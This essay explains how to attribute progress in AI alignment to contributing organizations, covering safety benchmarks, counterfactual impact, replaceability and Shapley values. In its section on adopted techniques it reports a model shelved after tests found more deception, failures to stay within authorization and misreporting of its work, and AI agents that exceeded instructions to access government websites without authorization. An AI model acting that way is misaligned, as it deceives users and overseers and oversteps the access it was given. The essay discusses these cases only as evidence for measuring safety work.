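# Attributing progress in AI alignment to the organizations that contribute to it

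## What is being divided, and why it is hard to divide

AI alignment is research and practice aimed at making AI systems reliably do what people intend and value. It includes training methods, tests for unwanted behaviour (such as a model misreporting what it has done), and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer. Attribution means working out how much of the field's progress each contributing organization caused, or how much credit each should get, which may be a different question.

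Many kinds of organization contribute to alignment. AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind run alignment teams alongside their product teams. Non-profits such as METR and Apollo Research evaluate the companies' models. University groups publish papers and train doctoral students, while training programmes such as MATS bring in newcomers, many of whom go on to work elsewhere. Foundations fund much of this work, and a few governments have set up their own institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Several of these organizations can contribute to a single result. A doctoral student on a foundation grant might start developing a method, which is then seriously tested for the first time at a non-profit and affects the public only once a company trains a model with it.

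The field is small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists 70 organizations that do technical AI safety work, 67 of them still active, with the equivalent of 604 full-time workers between them. About 500 more people work on policy, governance and advocacy at 49 organizations. For 2022, the same author estimated 300 technical workers and 100 in the other group. Technical headcount has grown by about 21% a year, and if that rate held, it would have reached about 730 by autumn 2026.

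These numbers are rough, and "AI safety" is broader than alignment because it includes security and misuse. The author found organizations with web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated staff numbers from their websites. A commenter from the Center for Human-Compatible AI objected that this method counts people at organizations that brand themselves as safety organizations, but leaves out academics who do the same work under another name, people who do it part-time, and many Chinese groups. The table lists 10 people at the commenter's own centre, which the commenter estimates has 18. The table also has overcounts. It lists 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a member of its staff thought perhaps a quarter of them worked on relevant questions. Omissions distort attribution more than overcounts do, because an organization missing from the list cannot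 receive credit, and its contributions are credited to other organizations instead.

### Three reasons to ask

People want attribution for different purposes, and an answer that suits one purpose can be badly misleading for another. For example, a small non-profit might invent a test for deceptive behaviour that three AI companies then adopt.

A funder deciding on a grant wants to know what the next dollar would buy, so the test matters to the funder only as evidence of what the team would do next. If the team has no second idea, or already has more money than it can use, the right grant may be zero, even if the first idea was very good.

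A prize committee judges past work. It wants the shares to add up to the whole, so that it does not credit the same achievement twice, and it has to decide how much credit the companies' engineers deserve for making the test run on real systems. It may also want to reward the non-profit even if somebody else would have invented the same test six months later, a fact the funder would weigh quite differently.

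Other people want to learn what worked so they can repeat it. They need to know whether the companies adopted the test because it was cleverly designed, because it was free and ran in an afternoon, or because one of its inventors used to work there. They would learn almost nothing about this from a correct division of credit, such as 40% to one organization and 60% to another.

### A value for every set of organizations

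The funder's and the committee's questions are both formally about a value function, v(S), which measures the progress that would exist if only the organizations in the set S had acted. S can be a single organization, all of them, or any combination in between.

Most of the trouble comes from joint production, and two organizations are enough to show it. A non-profit has a test that reveals whether a model conceals its actions from users, but no access to any unreleased model. A company has an unreleased model, and would hold it back if it knew of such a problem, but has no test. Call the benefit of catching the problem 10 units. Then

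v(nobody) = 0, v(non-profit) = 0, v(company) = 0, v(both) = 10.

Each organization can truthfully say that there would have been no progress without it. But if each is credited with all 10 units, the credit adds up to 20. Although the example gives every value of v, no fact about it determines how to divide the 10 units, so someone has to choose a rule. An even split of 5 and 5 looks natural and may well be right.

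In real cases nobody knows v either. With 67 active technical organizations there are 2^67 possible sets, about 148 quintillion, and only one has occurred, the set in which every organization acted. The value of every other set is an estimate, which also depends on what "had not acted" means, since an absent organization's staff might have left the field or done similar work elsewhere.

### Finding something to measure

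The 10 units were invented. Alignment has no agreed unit of progress, so an evaluator has to pick one before dividing anything. The most natural candidates are papers, benchmark scores, techniques that developers adopt, incident rates, and expert judgement.

Papers are the easiest contributions to count. But a count leaves out research that companies don't publish, and it gives a paper that nobody used the same weight as one that changed how companies train models. It also depends on who decides which papers are about safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) argues that this decision is often sociological: work from a safety team or a famous safety researcher tends to get the label by default, and grant applicants have a reason to describe capability research in safety terms.

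#### Benchmark scores and the safetywashing study

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. Scores are public and easy to obtain, so they look like a natural way to measure v(S). "Safetywashing" (2024) mainly checks whether safety benchmarks measure anything apart from how capable a model is. If they don't, a company can train a bigger model and present its higher score as a safety advance, which is what "safetywashing" means.

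The method is simple enough to follow in full. The researchers took 26 chat models and their scores on 12 capability benchmarks covering such things as mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They put the scores in a table B, one row per model and one column per benchmark, and rescaled each column to mean 0 and variance 1. Principal component analysis then found the single weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differed most, called PC₁. A model's capabilities score is its row of the table projected onto that combination:

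capabilities score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

This one number captured 70.8% of the variation among the chat models. Finally, the researchers oriented every safety score so that higher meant safer, and computed the Spearman correlation between the capabilities scores and the scores on each safety benchmark. Spearman correlation compares two rankings. It is 100% when they match, 0 when they are unrelated, and −100% when one is the reverse of the other. The researchers also computed the correlation between the safety scores and training compute, the amount of calculation that went into making each model.

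| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, used in research on supervising stronger models | 77.7% | 77.2% |
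| Discrim-Eval | Unequal treatment of groups in decisions | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that try to defeat safeguards | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% | −91.1% |

For comparison, capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so the first four rows are at least as close to general capability as capability benchmarks are to each other. Ren and colleagues treated any correlation under 40% as low, and concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined closely tracked capability and compute.

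The choice of scoring rule alone could determine how credit is divided. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, correlated with accuracy at 95.5% across language models. It is the sum of a miscalibration term and a term that shrinks as the model gets more answers right. The square root of the miscalibration term alone correlated with accuracy at only 20.1%.

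Suppose a company's TruthfulQA score rises from one model to the next. The rise could come entirely from a larger training run, and an evaluator who credits the truthfulness team is probably crediting the wrong people. Even if scores correlate highly with training compute, the improvement can still be real and the team may have contributed to it. The direct way to check is to compare the same model with and without the team's method. Ren and colleagues noted that some research areas have had norms of holding the model constant, but that these norms tend to erode once a benchmark becomes popular.

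The bottom of the table misleads in the opposite direction. As models learn more, they learn more that would help someone build a weapon, so the WMDP score falls by default. A team could remove much of the hazardous knowledge from a strong new model and still see a score no better than last year's. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) likewise points out that an evaluator may judge OpenAI's GPT-5 worse than its GPT-2 because GPT-2 could not have produced a weapon design at all. Anyone using such scores has to say whether progress means less danger in total or less danger than a model of the same strength would otherwise pose.

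#### What followed the 2024 study

The correlations describe models of the Llama 2 and Llama 3 generation, which are now outdated. In 2024 the worry was that safety scores measured capability. By 2026 researchers were also finding that safety scores were inconsistent with one another.

In the largest follow-up, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety, and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure. Two benchmarks that both measure bias, for example, should rank the models in roughly the same order. For the safety concepts, the agreement was often weak. The researchers allow that the benchmarks may capture different and equally valid sides of a broad idea, so weak agreement does not prove any of them faulty. But an organization's apparent contribution to "reducing bias" could depend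 on which bias test the evaluator chose.

They also found that accuracy on BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes, was mislabelled as a measure of bias. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks. Ren and colleagues had already warned in 2024 that one part of BBQ correlated with capability at 76.8%, and had criticized Google DeepMind for reporting that part as a safety result. Two years later, according to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy was often the only bias figure in commercial model releases.

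Benchmarks for agents, which are models that act through software tools, have similar problems. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, re-ran four of these benchmarks on up to 22 models. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of an agent's actions and labels each one safe or unsafe. The headline score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right. A program that always answers "unsafe" scores 2π/(1+π), where π is the share of records that are unsafe. In R-Judge π is 0.527, so the program scores 0.690, which is higher than five of the 21 models with usable results.

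The three benchmarks with broad coverage ranked the same 18 models differently. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, came first on AgentHarm and last at recognizing harmless records in R-Judge. AgentHarm's score measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes and leaves out the scorer's separate record of refusals, so an agent that tries and fails can look as safe as one that refuses. Wang and colleagues also warned about small samples. The correlation between the two benchmarks was −0.64 with seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but +0.02 with 18. An evaluator comparing the flagship models of five or six companies has even fewer data points than the seven-model sample.

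Safety scores still correlate with capability, but the strength of the correlation depends on the metric. On R-Judge, scores on a general knowledge test correlated at +0.71 with balanced accuracy, which averages performance on safe and unsafe records, but at only +0.16 with the share of harmless records that a model correctly cleared. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of research on agents, describes capability and safety gains as only partly correlated. It reports that training aimed specifically at safety reduced agents' vulnerability by substantially more than growth in capability would predict. An evaluator could credit that additional reduction to safety work, but finding it requires a comparison that isolates the training, which a leaderboard does not provide.

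#### Techniques that developers adopt

When a company adopts a technique, someone with a product at stake has judged it worthwhile. Adoption also leaves dated, public evidence. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before the company continues any training run of a certain advanced kind. The long-term aim is a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in other safety-critical industries. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the safeguards at each stage of a model's life, including isolated environments during research and alignment tests around internal use.

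An evaluator can check whether these safeguards are in place, but that doesn't measure how much they reduce risk, and it is a poor guide to who deserves credit for them. Some of the credit for safety cases, for example, belongs to engineers in other industries who may never have thought about AI.

When a test result changes a company's decision, that is stronger evidence than a published guideline. For example, on the day OpenAI issued its guidelines on safety cases, news came out that it had dropped the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing. According to Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model was less lazy than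 before but fell short on staying within its authorization and on telling users what work it had done. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, said the tests had also found more deception than in the previous model.

Here alignment tests contributed to a decision that had a downside for the company, an effect that benchmark scores cannot measure. It is not obvious whether to count the event as progress or as a setback. The testing worked, and users did not get a model that misreported its own actions. But the company had built a model that deceived more than its predecessor, which is a step backwards if progress is measured by how well the newest models behave.

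It is also unclear who caused the decision. The researchers who raised the concerns, the people who designed the tests, and the managers who set the standard and kept to it all had a part. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, also describes outside pressures. The week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorization. Industry leaders were calling for a slowdown, and AI executives were due at the White House the next day. The tests might have been enough without these pressures. If not, this is the two-organization case with many more parties, and a list of organizations does not separate those inside the same company.

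#### Incidents

The rate of harmful incidents is hard to establish, though it seems the most direct measure of alignment, which is supposed to prevent harm. Incident counts have to be adjusted for how much AI is used, because a rise may only mean that more people are using AI for more things. The counts also depend on someone noticing and reporting the incidents. The disclosures about government websites added incidents to OpenAI's record that would be missing from the record of a company with weaker monitoring or less candour.

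Classification causes a further problem. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, runs a monitor that collects news articles about AI and sorts them into incidents, where harm has happened, and hazards, where it plausibly could. When OpenAI delayed releasing an open model in 2025 to run more safety tests, the monitor classified the delay as a hazard (OECD, *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, 2025). It also has an entry for OpenAI's pause in developing Astra over the model's hacking abilities (OECD, *OpenAI Pauses Astra AI Model Over Autonomous Cyberattack Risks*, 2026). The logic is defensible, because a dangerous model did exist in some sense. But anyone who adds up entries by company and treats a high total as a sign of poor safety will penalize developers for being careful. Counting only actual harms avoids this but leaves out prevented disasters.

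#### Expert judgement

Experts can weigh all of this together, including unpublished work and near misses, and can allow for one benchmark being worthless and another good. But their judgement has no independent check. Ren and colleagues set out the arguments researchers give for and against various kinds of safety work, and found that plausible reasoning was a poor guide to which benchmarks track capability. They also called alignment theory, the practice of reasoning from large risks down to research problems, counterproductive as a guide for machine learning research. Many people at the organizations on the 2025 list would reject that, so one panel of well-informed experts could judge an organization's contribution positive and another could judge it negative. And in a field of about 1,100 people, many of those who know enough to judge an organization have worked there, competed with it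 for grants, or hope to be hired by it.

### Gross and net effects

An organization can both improve and worsen any of these measures. Its gross effects are its benefits and harms listed separately, and its net effect is their sum.

A non-profit might publish research that adds 8 units of progress, but also give advice that helps a company release stronger models before anyone can make them safe, which sets progress back by 7 units. Its gross effects are +8 and −7, and its net effect is +1. The value function includes only the net effect, so a value near zero could mean either that an organization did nothing or that its effects nearly cancelled out.

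## Counterfactual impact: the world without one organization

The simplest way to estimate what an organization contributed is to imagine the world without it. Its counterfactual impact is the value of the world with the organization minus the value of the world without it. If N is the set of all the organizations that acted, and i is one of them, then

counterfactual impact of i = v(N) − v(N without i)

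Since v(N) is the progress that actually happened, an evaluator has to imagine only one other world, instead of the quintillions that a complete value function covers. The result depends heavily on how they imagine that world.

### Making an estimate

Suppose a non-profit invented a test for deceptive behaviour, and three AI companies then adopted it. To estimate the non-profit's impact, an evaluator first has to choose a world to compare with the real one. In that world, the non-profit might never have been founded, or it might have worked on something else. A funder might instead be interested in a world where the non-profit existed but did not receive last year's grant. If the team had already finished the test when the grant arrived, the grant had no impact on the test, however large the non-profit's impact was.

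The evaluator also has to decide what the staff would have done otherwise. If the inventors had joined an alignment team at one of the companies, they might have built much the same test there.

Next, the evaluator asks who else would have filled the gap, and when. Rival teams may have had similar drafts or grant applications, and the companies may know what they would have used instead. The evaluator can value the difference only after answering this question, and has to include whatever those who would have filled the gap did with the time or money they saved.

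Sempere, in *Shapley values* (2019), works through a case from global health. A charity, the Against Malaria Foundation, spends $1 million on mosquito nets. Without the charity, the British government's aid department would have spent $500,000 on nets, but it now spends that money on something half as valuable. Measured in dollars' worth of nets, the charity's counterfactual impact is

1,000,000 − 500,000 + 250,000 = 750,000

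An evaluator would get 500,000 by counting only nets and 1 million by reading only the charity's accounts. The same arithmetic applies to two foundations that fund alignment research, if one would fund a project that the other declined.

### Figures that do not add up

Two organizations can each be necessary for the same result, like the non-profit with the test and the company with the unreleased model. If the result is worth 12 units, each has a counterfactual impact of 12 − 0 = 12, so their impacts add up to 24. This double counting gets worse with more organizations. If ten were necessary, the total would be 120.

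Each figure still correctly describes what the world would have lost without that organization, but it is a mistake to add the figures together. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* gives the example of a debate won by two judges to one. The winner and the two judges who voted for the winner are each counterfactually responsible for the victory, so adding their contributions would count one victory three times.

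The opposite problem arises when organizations can stand in for one another. Suppose that A and B can each supply a training method, and C supplies the only test that makes the method usable. The result is worth 12 if C acts together with A, B or both, and nothing otherwise. All three acted, so their counterfactual impacts are

A: v(A, B, C) − v(B, C) = 12 − 12 = 0

B: v(A, B, C) − v(A, C) = 12 − 12 = 0

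C: v(A, B, C) − v(A, B) = 12 − 0 = 12

These figures do add up to 12, but A and B get no credit, although the result was impossible without a method and only they could supply one. C gets all the credit because it had no substitute, not necessarily because it was cleverer or worked harder. The figures also depend on where one organization ends and another begins. If A and B were two teams at the same company, that company and C would each have an impact of 12, making the total 24 again. Shapley values, the subject of the next section, give A and B a share of the credit.

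Harms can disappear in the same way. Sempere gives an example in which ten people each replicate OpenAI's GPT-2 and release it freely. The first release causes all 10 million units of harm. Each person can truthfully say that the other nine would have done it anyway, so each person's counterfactual harm is zero. An AI company can make the same argument about joining a race that its rivals would run without it.

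The zeros for A and B also depend partly on hindsight. Manheim's *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* discusses the Covid vaccines from AstraZeneca, Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna, which Western regulators first authorized in the same month. In hindsight, each made little difference because the other two were available, but nobody knew beforehand which would work. If each team had an independent 50% chance of success, a given team had a 12.5% chance (0.5³) of being the only one to succeed. By the same reasoning, if A's and B's methods each had a 50% chance of working, A's expected impact beforehand was 12 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 3 units.

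Manheim worried that funders who reason like this will invest too little, because the three teams' figures add up to 37.5% of the value of a vaccine, while the chance that at least one team succeeds is 87.5%. A commenter replied that 12.5% is the right figure for a team that knows the other two will go ahead, but not if the others are deciding in the same way. Suppose a vaccine is worth 6 units and each attempt costs 1. A second attempt is worth making because it adds 1.5 units, but a third adds only 0.75. If all three teams correctly conclude that a third attempt is a waste and withdraw, there is no vaccine. To avoid this, they need to agree on which two go ahead.

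### Credit for arriving early

If one group hadn't done a piece of research, another would often have done it later. The first group's contribution is then the time it saved. If a method produces 10 units of benefit a year, and somebody else would have developed an equally good one six months later, the counterfactual impact is 10 × 0.5 = 5 units. If the method stays in use for 20 years, it produces 200 units in total, but 195 of them would have come anyway, so crediting its inventors with all 200 would overstate their impact by a factor of 40.

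The length of the delay is a guess, and the unlikely guesses can matter most. Say there is an 80% chance that the method would have arrived six months later, and a 20% chance that it would have taken another five years. The expected impact is

0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 50 = 14 units

Ten of those 14 units come from the less likely case. An evaluator should therefore probably spend more effort on whether there was a rival than on whether the nearest one was five or seven months behind.

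This arithmetic treats every month as equally valuable, which can be badly wrong. If a company is about to release a model that misleads its users, a test that arrives six months early might prevent most of the harm it ever could. If nobody is ready to use the test for a year, those six months may be worth nothing. Once somebody else has published the method, the rival team can also work on something new, and as with the mosquito nets, the value of that work belongs in the estimate.

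### Replaceability in hiring

Replaceability is the degree to which others would have done the same work if the organization had not. The idea also applies to individuals, and became well known through 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. The non-profit's standard example was a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If the surgeon had not taken the job, someone else probably would have, so the surgeon's true impact is less than 100 lives.

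In 80,000 Hours' *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015), Benjamin Todd apologized for sometimes making the replaceability argument sound too simple, which may have put people off good jobs. The argument shows that someone's impact is smaller than it looks, but not how much smaller. The employer may not find anyone else at the same salary. The best candidate may be much better than the runner-up, who is then free to do useful work elsewhere. Todd applied the same caution to harmful jobs, because a large harm is still large if replaceability halves it. He suggested that candidates could find out how replaceable they are by asking the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire them.

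According to *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values*, in most situations the next-best candidate would have done the job and would probably have had similar values and skills. In a field as small as alignment, that candidate, if not hired, may well take another alignment job, displacing a third person, who displaces a fourth, and so on. The field may gain from people fitting their jobs better, but it grows only if the chain ends with somebody filling a post that would have stayed empty.

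A training programme that places someone in a job may only have moved a person around. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) argues that a placement adds to the field only if the person would not have entered it anyway and the employer would not otherwise have filled the post equally well.

Programmes have some evidence on the first question, mostly from participant surveys. The *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that 24% of that winter's scholars might otherwise have done independent alignment research without a mentor, and 21% might have worked at a technology company on something other than alignment. Scholars could choose several answers, so these groups may overlap. In another MATS survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters reads this as a warning, because people that motivated are the most likely to have entered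 the field without the programme.

None of the 17 programmes that Thomas-Walters audited had published anything on the second question. The nearest evidence was a remark by 80,000 Hours that, in 15 of its headhunting placements, the employer hired someone it had not otherwise been considering. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers, when they hire, who else was on the final list and what they would have done if the successful candidate had not applied.

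An organization's counterfactual impact would depend on whether the field is short of people or of jobs. Sempere imagines one job worth 100 units and seven qualified applicants who would otherwise be idle. Each applicant's counterfactual impact is 0 and the hiring organization's is 100, so a programme that trains an eighth applicant adds nothing. The junior job market in alignment may be close to this. Thomas-Walters's review cites an estimate that research programmes will produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026, while the field had about 1,100 workers in 2025. The review also found shortages of senior mentors, experienced operators and grantmakers, who would be much harder to replace.

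Ryan Kidd of MATS objected that its main aim is to get talented people into safety careers sooner, not to be the only way in. Among its alumni, 10% reported that MATS had brought forward a publication by more than six months, and another 14% by one to six months. An evaluator can value this reported acceleration as such. Kidd also reported that 78% of those surveyed thought MATS was "possibly" or "probably" necessary for their publication. That figure is harder to use, because "possibly" could mean a 5% chance. *Where do MATS alumni go*, an analysis of a 2025 survey with 123 respondents, warns that the alumni's views of what MATS caused are subjective and not a controlled estimate.

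A programme can also help when it changes nobody's career, because its selection process saves employers the effort of searching for candidates. Thomas-Walters accepted this point when a commenter raised it. Some alumni also create jobs rather than fill existing ones. In the *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, one respondent said that Apollo Research would not exist without MATS. Even if that is true, another non-profit might have done some of its evaluations if Apollo had not existed.

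### Individual and group counterfactuals

If each of several organizations was necessary for a result, dividing the credit between them seems fairer than giving each of them all of it. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the Share-of-the-Total View in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and used examples of rescue missions to argue that anyone who makes decisions by such shares will sometimes make bad ones.

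Floodwater has trapped a hundred miners, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that saves them. You could be one of the four, or you could go elsewhere and save ten other people on your own, in which case a fifth person will take your place. If all five of you go to the platform, your share is 20 lives, which is more than ten, so on the share view you should go. But if you do, the ten other people die, even though the other four rescuers could have saved the miners without you.

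In the second mission there is no fifth person, and you could save 50 people elsewhere. Your share of the platform rescue is only 25, so the share view implies that you should leave, even though the hundred would then die. Counterfactual impact gives the right answer in both cases, because going to the platform saves no additional lives in the first and a hundred in the second. Parfit accepted that each of the four rescuers in the second case saves a hundred lives, since each does so with the help of the others.

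The third mission is harder because five people stand on the platform when four would have been enough. None of them individually makes a difference, although together they save everyone. A and B are in the same position. Parfit answered that an act can be right because it belongs to a set of acts that together benefit people, even if it benefits nobody by itself.

That requires a rule for who belongs to the set. Parfit proposed the smallest group of people such that, if they had all acted differently, the benefit would not have occurred. In the third mission any two of the five would qualify, which gives ten pairs, and Parfit conceded that the rule needed something more. The rule doesn't clearly help A and B either, because the smallest group whose removal would have prevented the result is C alone. An evaluator can remove A and B together and get an impact of 12 for the pair, but then has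 to justify treating them as a pair.

Counterfactual reasoning can also lead a group to choose a worse outcome. Sempere describes two donors, Alice and Bob, with $1,000 each. Together they can fund a project worth 15 units. Separately, each can fund a project worth 10. If they fund the joint project, each has a counterfactual impact of 15, which looks better than 10. But the separate projects would have produced 20 units in total, not 15.

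Whether Alice is making a mistake depends on whether Bob's choice is still open. If Bob has already paid for half of the joint project and can't get the money back, Alice should complete it, because her $1,000 now buys 15 units there and 10 elsewhere. If Bob hasn't decided, they should agree to fund separate projects. On Parfit's view, someone who does the best thing available, given what others are doing, may still have gone wrong if they could have persuaded the group to do something better. Manheim argues that large funders nearly always face choices that are still open. They give money every year and adjust to one another, so a funder that treats the others' choices as settled overlooks its own influence on them.

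Parfit's case against shares is convincing as a guide to action. It is much less helpful for dividing credit afterwards, because the rescuers in his example are not competing for it.

### When progress comes in lumps

Even a funder who only wants to know the effect of the next dollar can go wrong by looking at the effect of the last one. Côté and Steuwer (2022) call this habit "myopic marginalism" in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*. They criticize the assumption that future returns will resemble past ones, not the counterfactual formula itself. The assumption works for mosquito nets, where one more net does about as much good as the one before.

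It fails when benefits are lumpy. In their example, a farmer wants to clear lumps of hardened magma from a field, and each lump takes two people to lift. One worker alone achieves nothing, and if the farmer concluded that the next worker would achieve nothing either, the lumps would never be cleared. Social norms can work similarly. Footbinding lasted about a thousand years in China and ended within a generation once a large enough minority had abandoned it.

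Suppose an organization is trying to get ten AI companies to adopt a common safety test, but the test will only become standard once enough of them have signed up. After persuading five companies, the organization may have produced no benefit yet. An evaluator who divides past benefits by past spending would then get zero, even though persuading a sixth company might lead the other four to join.

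One reply is to use probabilities. Parfit argued that even if a vote has only a one in a hundred million chance of deciding an American presidential election, its expected benefit can outweigh the effort of voting if the better candidate would benefit 200 million people. If the threshold for the safety test is equally likely to be any number from one to ten, and success is worth 12 units, then persuading each company has an expected value of 1.2 units before any have signed. If five sign without result, the threshold must be between six and ten, so the expected value of persuading the sixth rises to 2.4 units. The lack of results so far is therefore a reason to expect more from the next company, the opposite of what a myopic marginalist would predict.

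Côté and Steuwer doubt that anyone can get good probabilities in such cases. Often we know only that the threshold lies somewhere between one and everybody. Past cases are few and hard to compare, and it isn't obvious that ignorance justifies treating every number as equally likely. In the example there might also be no threshold, because some companies would never agree.

They also consider the reply that funders should prefer programmes with proven effects, given that up to 75% of the social programmes tested in one body of research had no measurable benefit. They answer that a method that can't detect lumpy benefits can't show that they are absent. Under uncertainty, caution and taking the risk are both reasonable. They would ask whether an organization is well run and transparent, whether it meets its own goals, and whether those goals plausibly lead to the outcome it wants, instead of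 trying to rank organizations precisely. This advice is sensible, but it gives a funder much less to go on than a number would.

### Which of the three uses it serves

Counterfactual impact suits the funder best, because a funder chooses between a world with the grant and a world without it. But the funder has to estimate the impact of the next grant, not of the organization's whole history, and has to redo the estimate after every decision. Someone who funds both A and B could drop A and lose nothing. If they then dropped B because the old estimate of B's impact was also zero, they would lose all 12 units.

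A prize committee should not use counterfactual impact to divide a prize, because it can assign 24 units of credit for a result worth 12, or assign all the credit to C and none to the organizations that supplied the method.

Making the estimate is some help to people who want to repeat a success, because they have to find out who the rivals were and how far behind they were. But they can't learn from the number itself why the companies adopted the test.

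## Shapley values: averaging over every order of arrival

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing what a group achieves together. If the organizations join the group one at a time, each is credited with whatever it adds when it joins. An organization's Shapley value is its average credit over every order in which they could join.

In the example of A, B and C, A and B can each supply a training method, C supplies the only test that makes a method usable, and the result is worth 12 units. Three organizations can join in six orders:

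| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| C, A, B | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| **Average** | **2** | **2** | **8** |

The counterfactual impacts of A, B and C were 0, 0 and 12. Counterfactual impact is what an organization adds when it joins last, and A adds nothing then because B is already there. The Shapley value averages over every order, including orders in which A is the first to bring a method that C can use. Sempere gives the example of Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus independently. Each has a counterfactual impact of zero but a Shapley value of half the total. Shapley values also assign responsibility for harms that counterfactual impact misses. The ten people who each release a copy of GPT-2 are each responsible for 1 million units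 of harm.

With many organizations it is easier to group the orders by who has already joined. For n organizations, the Shapley value of i is the sum, over every set S that does not contain i, of

|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here |S| is the number of organizations in S, and n! is the number of orders in which n organizations can join (3! = 6). The bracket is what i adds to S. As *Compositional RL* (2026) explains, the weight in front of the bracket is the fraction of orders in which every member of S comes before i and every other organization comes after. A adds something only when S contains C alone, so A's Shapley value is 1! × 1! / 3! × 12 = 2.

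### Four axioms

Shapley did not have to defend the averaging directly. He proved that only one rule satisfies four conditions:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the value of the whole result.
- Symmetry: two organizations that add the same amount to every set get the same share.
- Null player: an organization that adds nothing to any set gets nothing.
- Additivity: dividing two results separately and adding up the shares gives the same answer as dividing the combined result.

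The example shows why these axioms allow only one division of credit. Suppose there are three simpler results, each worth 12 units. The first needs A and C, the second needs B and C, and the third needs all three organizations. By the first three axioms, A and C get 6 each for the first result, B and C get 6 each for the second, and all three get 4 each for the third.

For every set of organizations, the original result and the third together have the same value as the first and second together. By additivity, adding 4 to A's share of the original result must therefore give 6, so A gets 2. B gets 2 by the same argument, and C gets 6 + 6 − 4 = 8.

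Symmetry can give equal credit to organizations that put in very different amounts of effort, because v measures only what they achieve. If two people at one organization built a necessary test in a month and fifty people at another spent three years on an equally necessary model, each organization gets half the credit. A prize committee that wants to reward effort needs a different rule.

### Who counts as a player

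The axioms take the list of organizations as given, but the shares depend heavily on it. If three organizations are each necessary for a result worth 12 units, they get 4 each. If two of them merge and continue the same work, their combined share falls from 8 to 6, and the third organization's share rises from 4 to 6 even though its work hasn't changed.

Merging has the opposite effect on organizations that can replace each other. A and B together get 4 units, but they would get 6 if they merged, and C would fall from 8 to 6. Counting a company's alignment teams separately might therefore raise or lower its total credit, depending on whether the teams need one another or duplicate one another.

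Sempere works through a larger case, in which an Indian state spends $60 million to vaccinate 3 million people and a charity spends $100,000 on reminders that bring in another 500,000. If the state counts as one player, the charity's share is 250,000 vaccinations, at $0.40 each. If the state is really ten bodies, all of them necessary, the charity's share falls to about 45,000, at $2.20 each. Counting the state as ten players instead of one raises the charity's cost per vaccination more than fivefold, though the charity still looks cheaper than the government.

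Funders raise the same problem. Suppose a foundation paid for C's test, and C could not have built it otherwise. If the foundation counts as a player, it and C get 5 units each, and A and B get 1 each. If it doesn't, A and B get 2 each and C gets 8, as before. In another of Sempere's examples, saving a life takes a charity, a research group that recommends it, a philosopher who popularizes it and a donor, so each gets a quarter of the credit. If there were 100 necessary parties, the donor would get a hundredth, and the donation would look 25 times less cost-effective even if it saved as many lives.

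Evaluators also have to decide whether to count organizations that could have helped but didn't. If a job worth 100 units has seven equally qualified applicants, the employer adds 100 unless it comes first in the order, which happens one time in eight. Its Shapley value is 87.5, and each applicant's is about 1.8. (Sempere's published figures, 85.71 and 2.38, are correct for six applicants, not seven.) Each rejected applicant gets as much credit as the one who did the work. If only the successful applicant counts as a player, that person and the employer get 50 each.

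Suppliers of AI models are a harder case. An alignment team might use a company's model to write most of the code for a new test. Players in a Shapley calculation don't have to be people or organizations. *Compositional RL*, for example, calculates Shapley values for language models that solve problems together. If no other model could have written the code, the supplier gets as much credit as the team. If one rival model would have done equally well, and both suppliers are included as players, the suppliers are in the same position as A and B, and each gets 2 of the 12 units.

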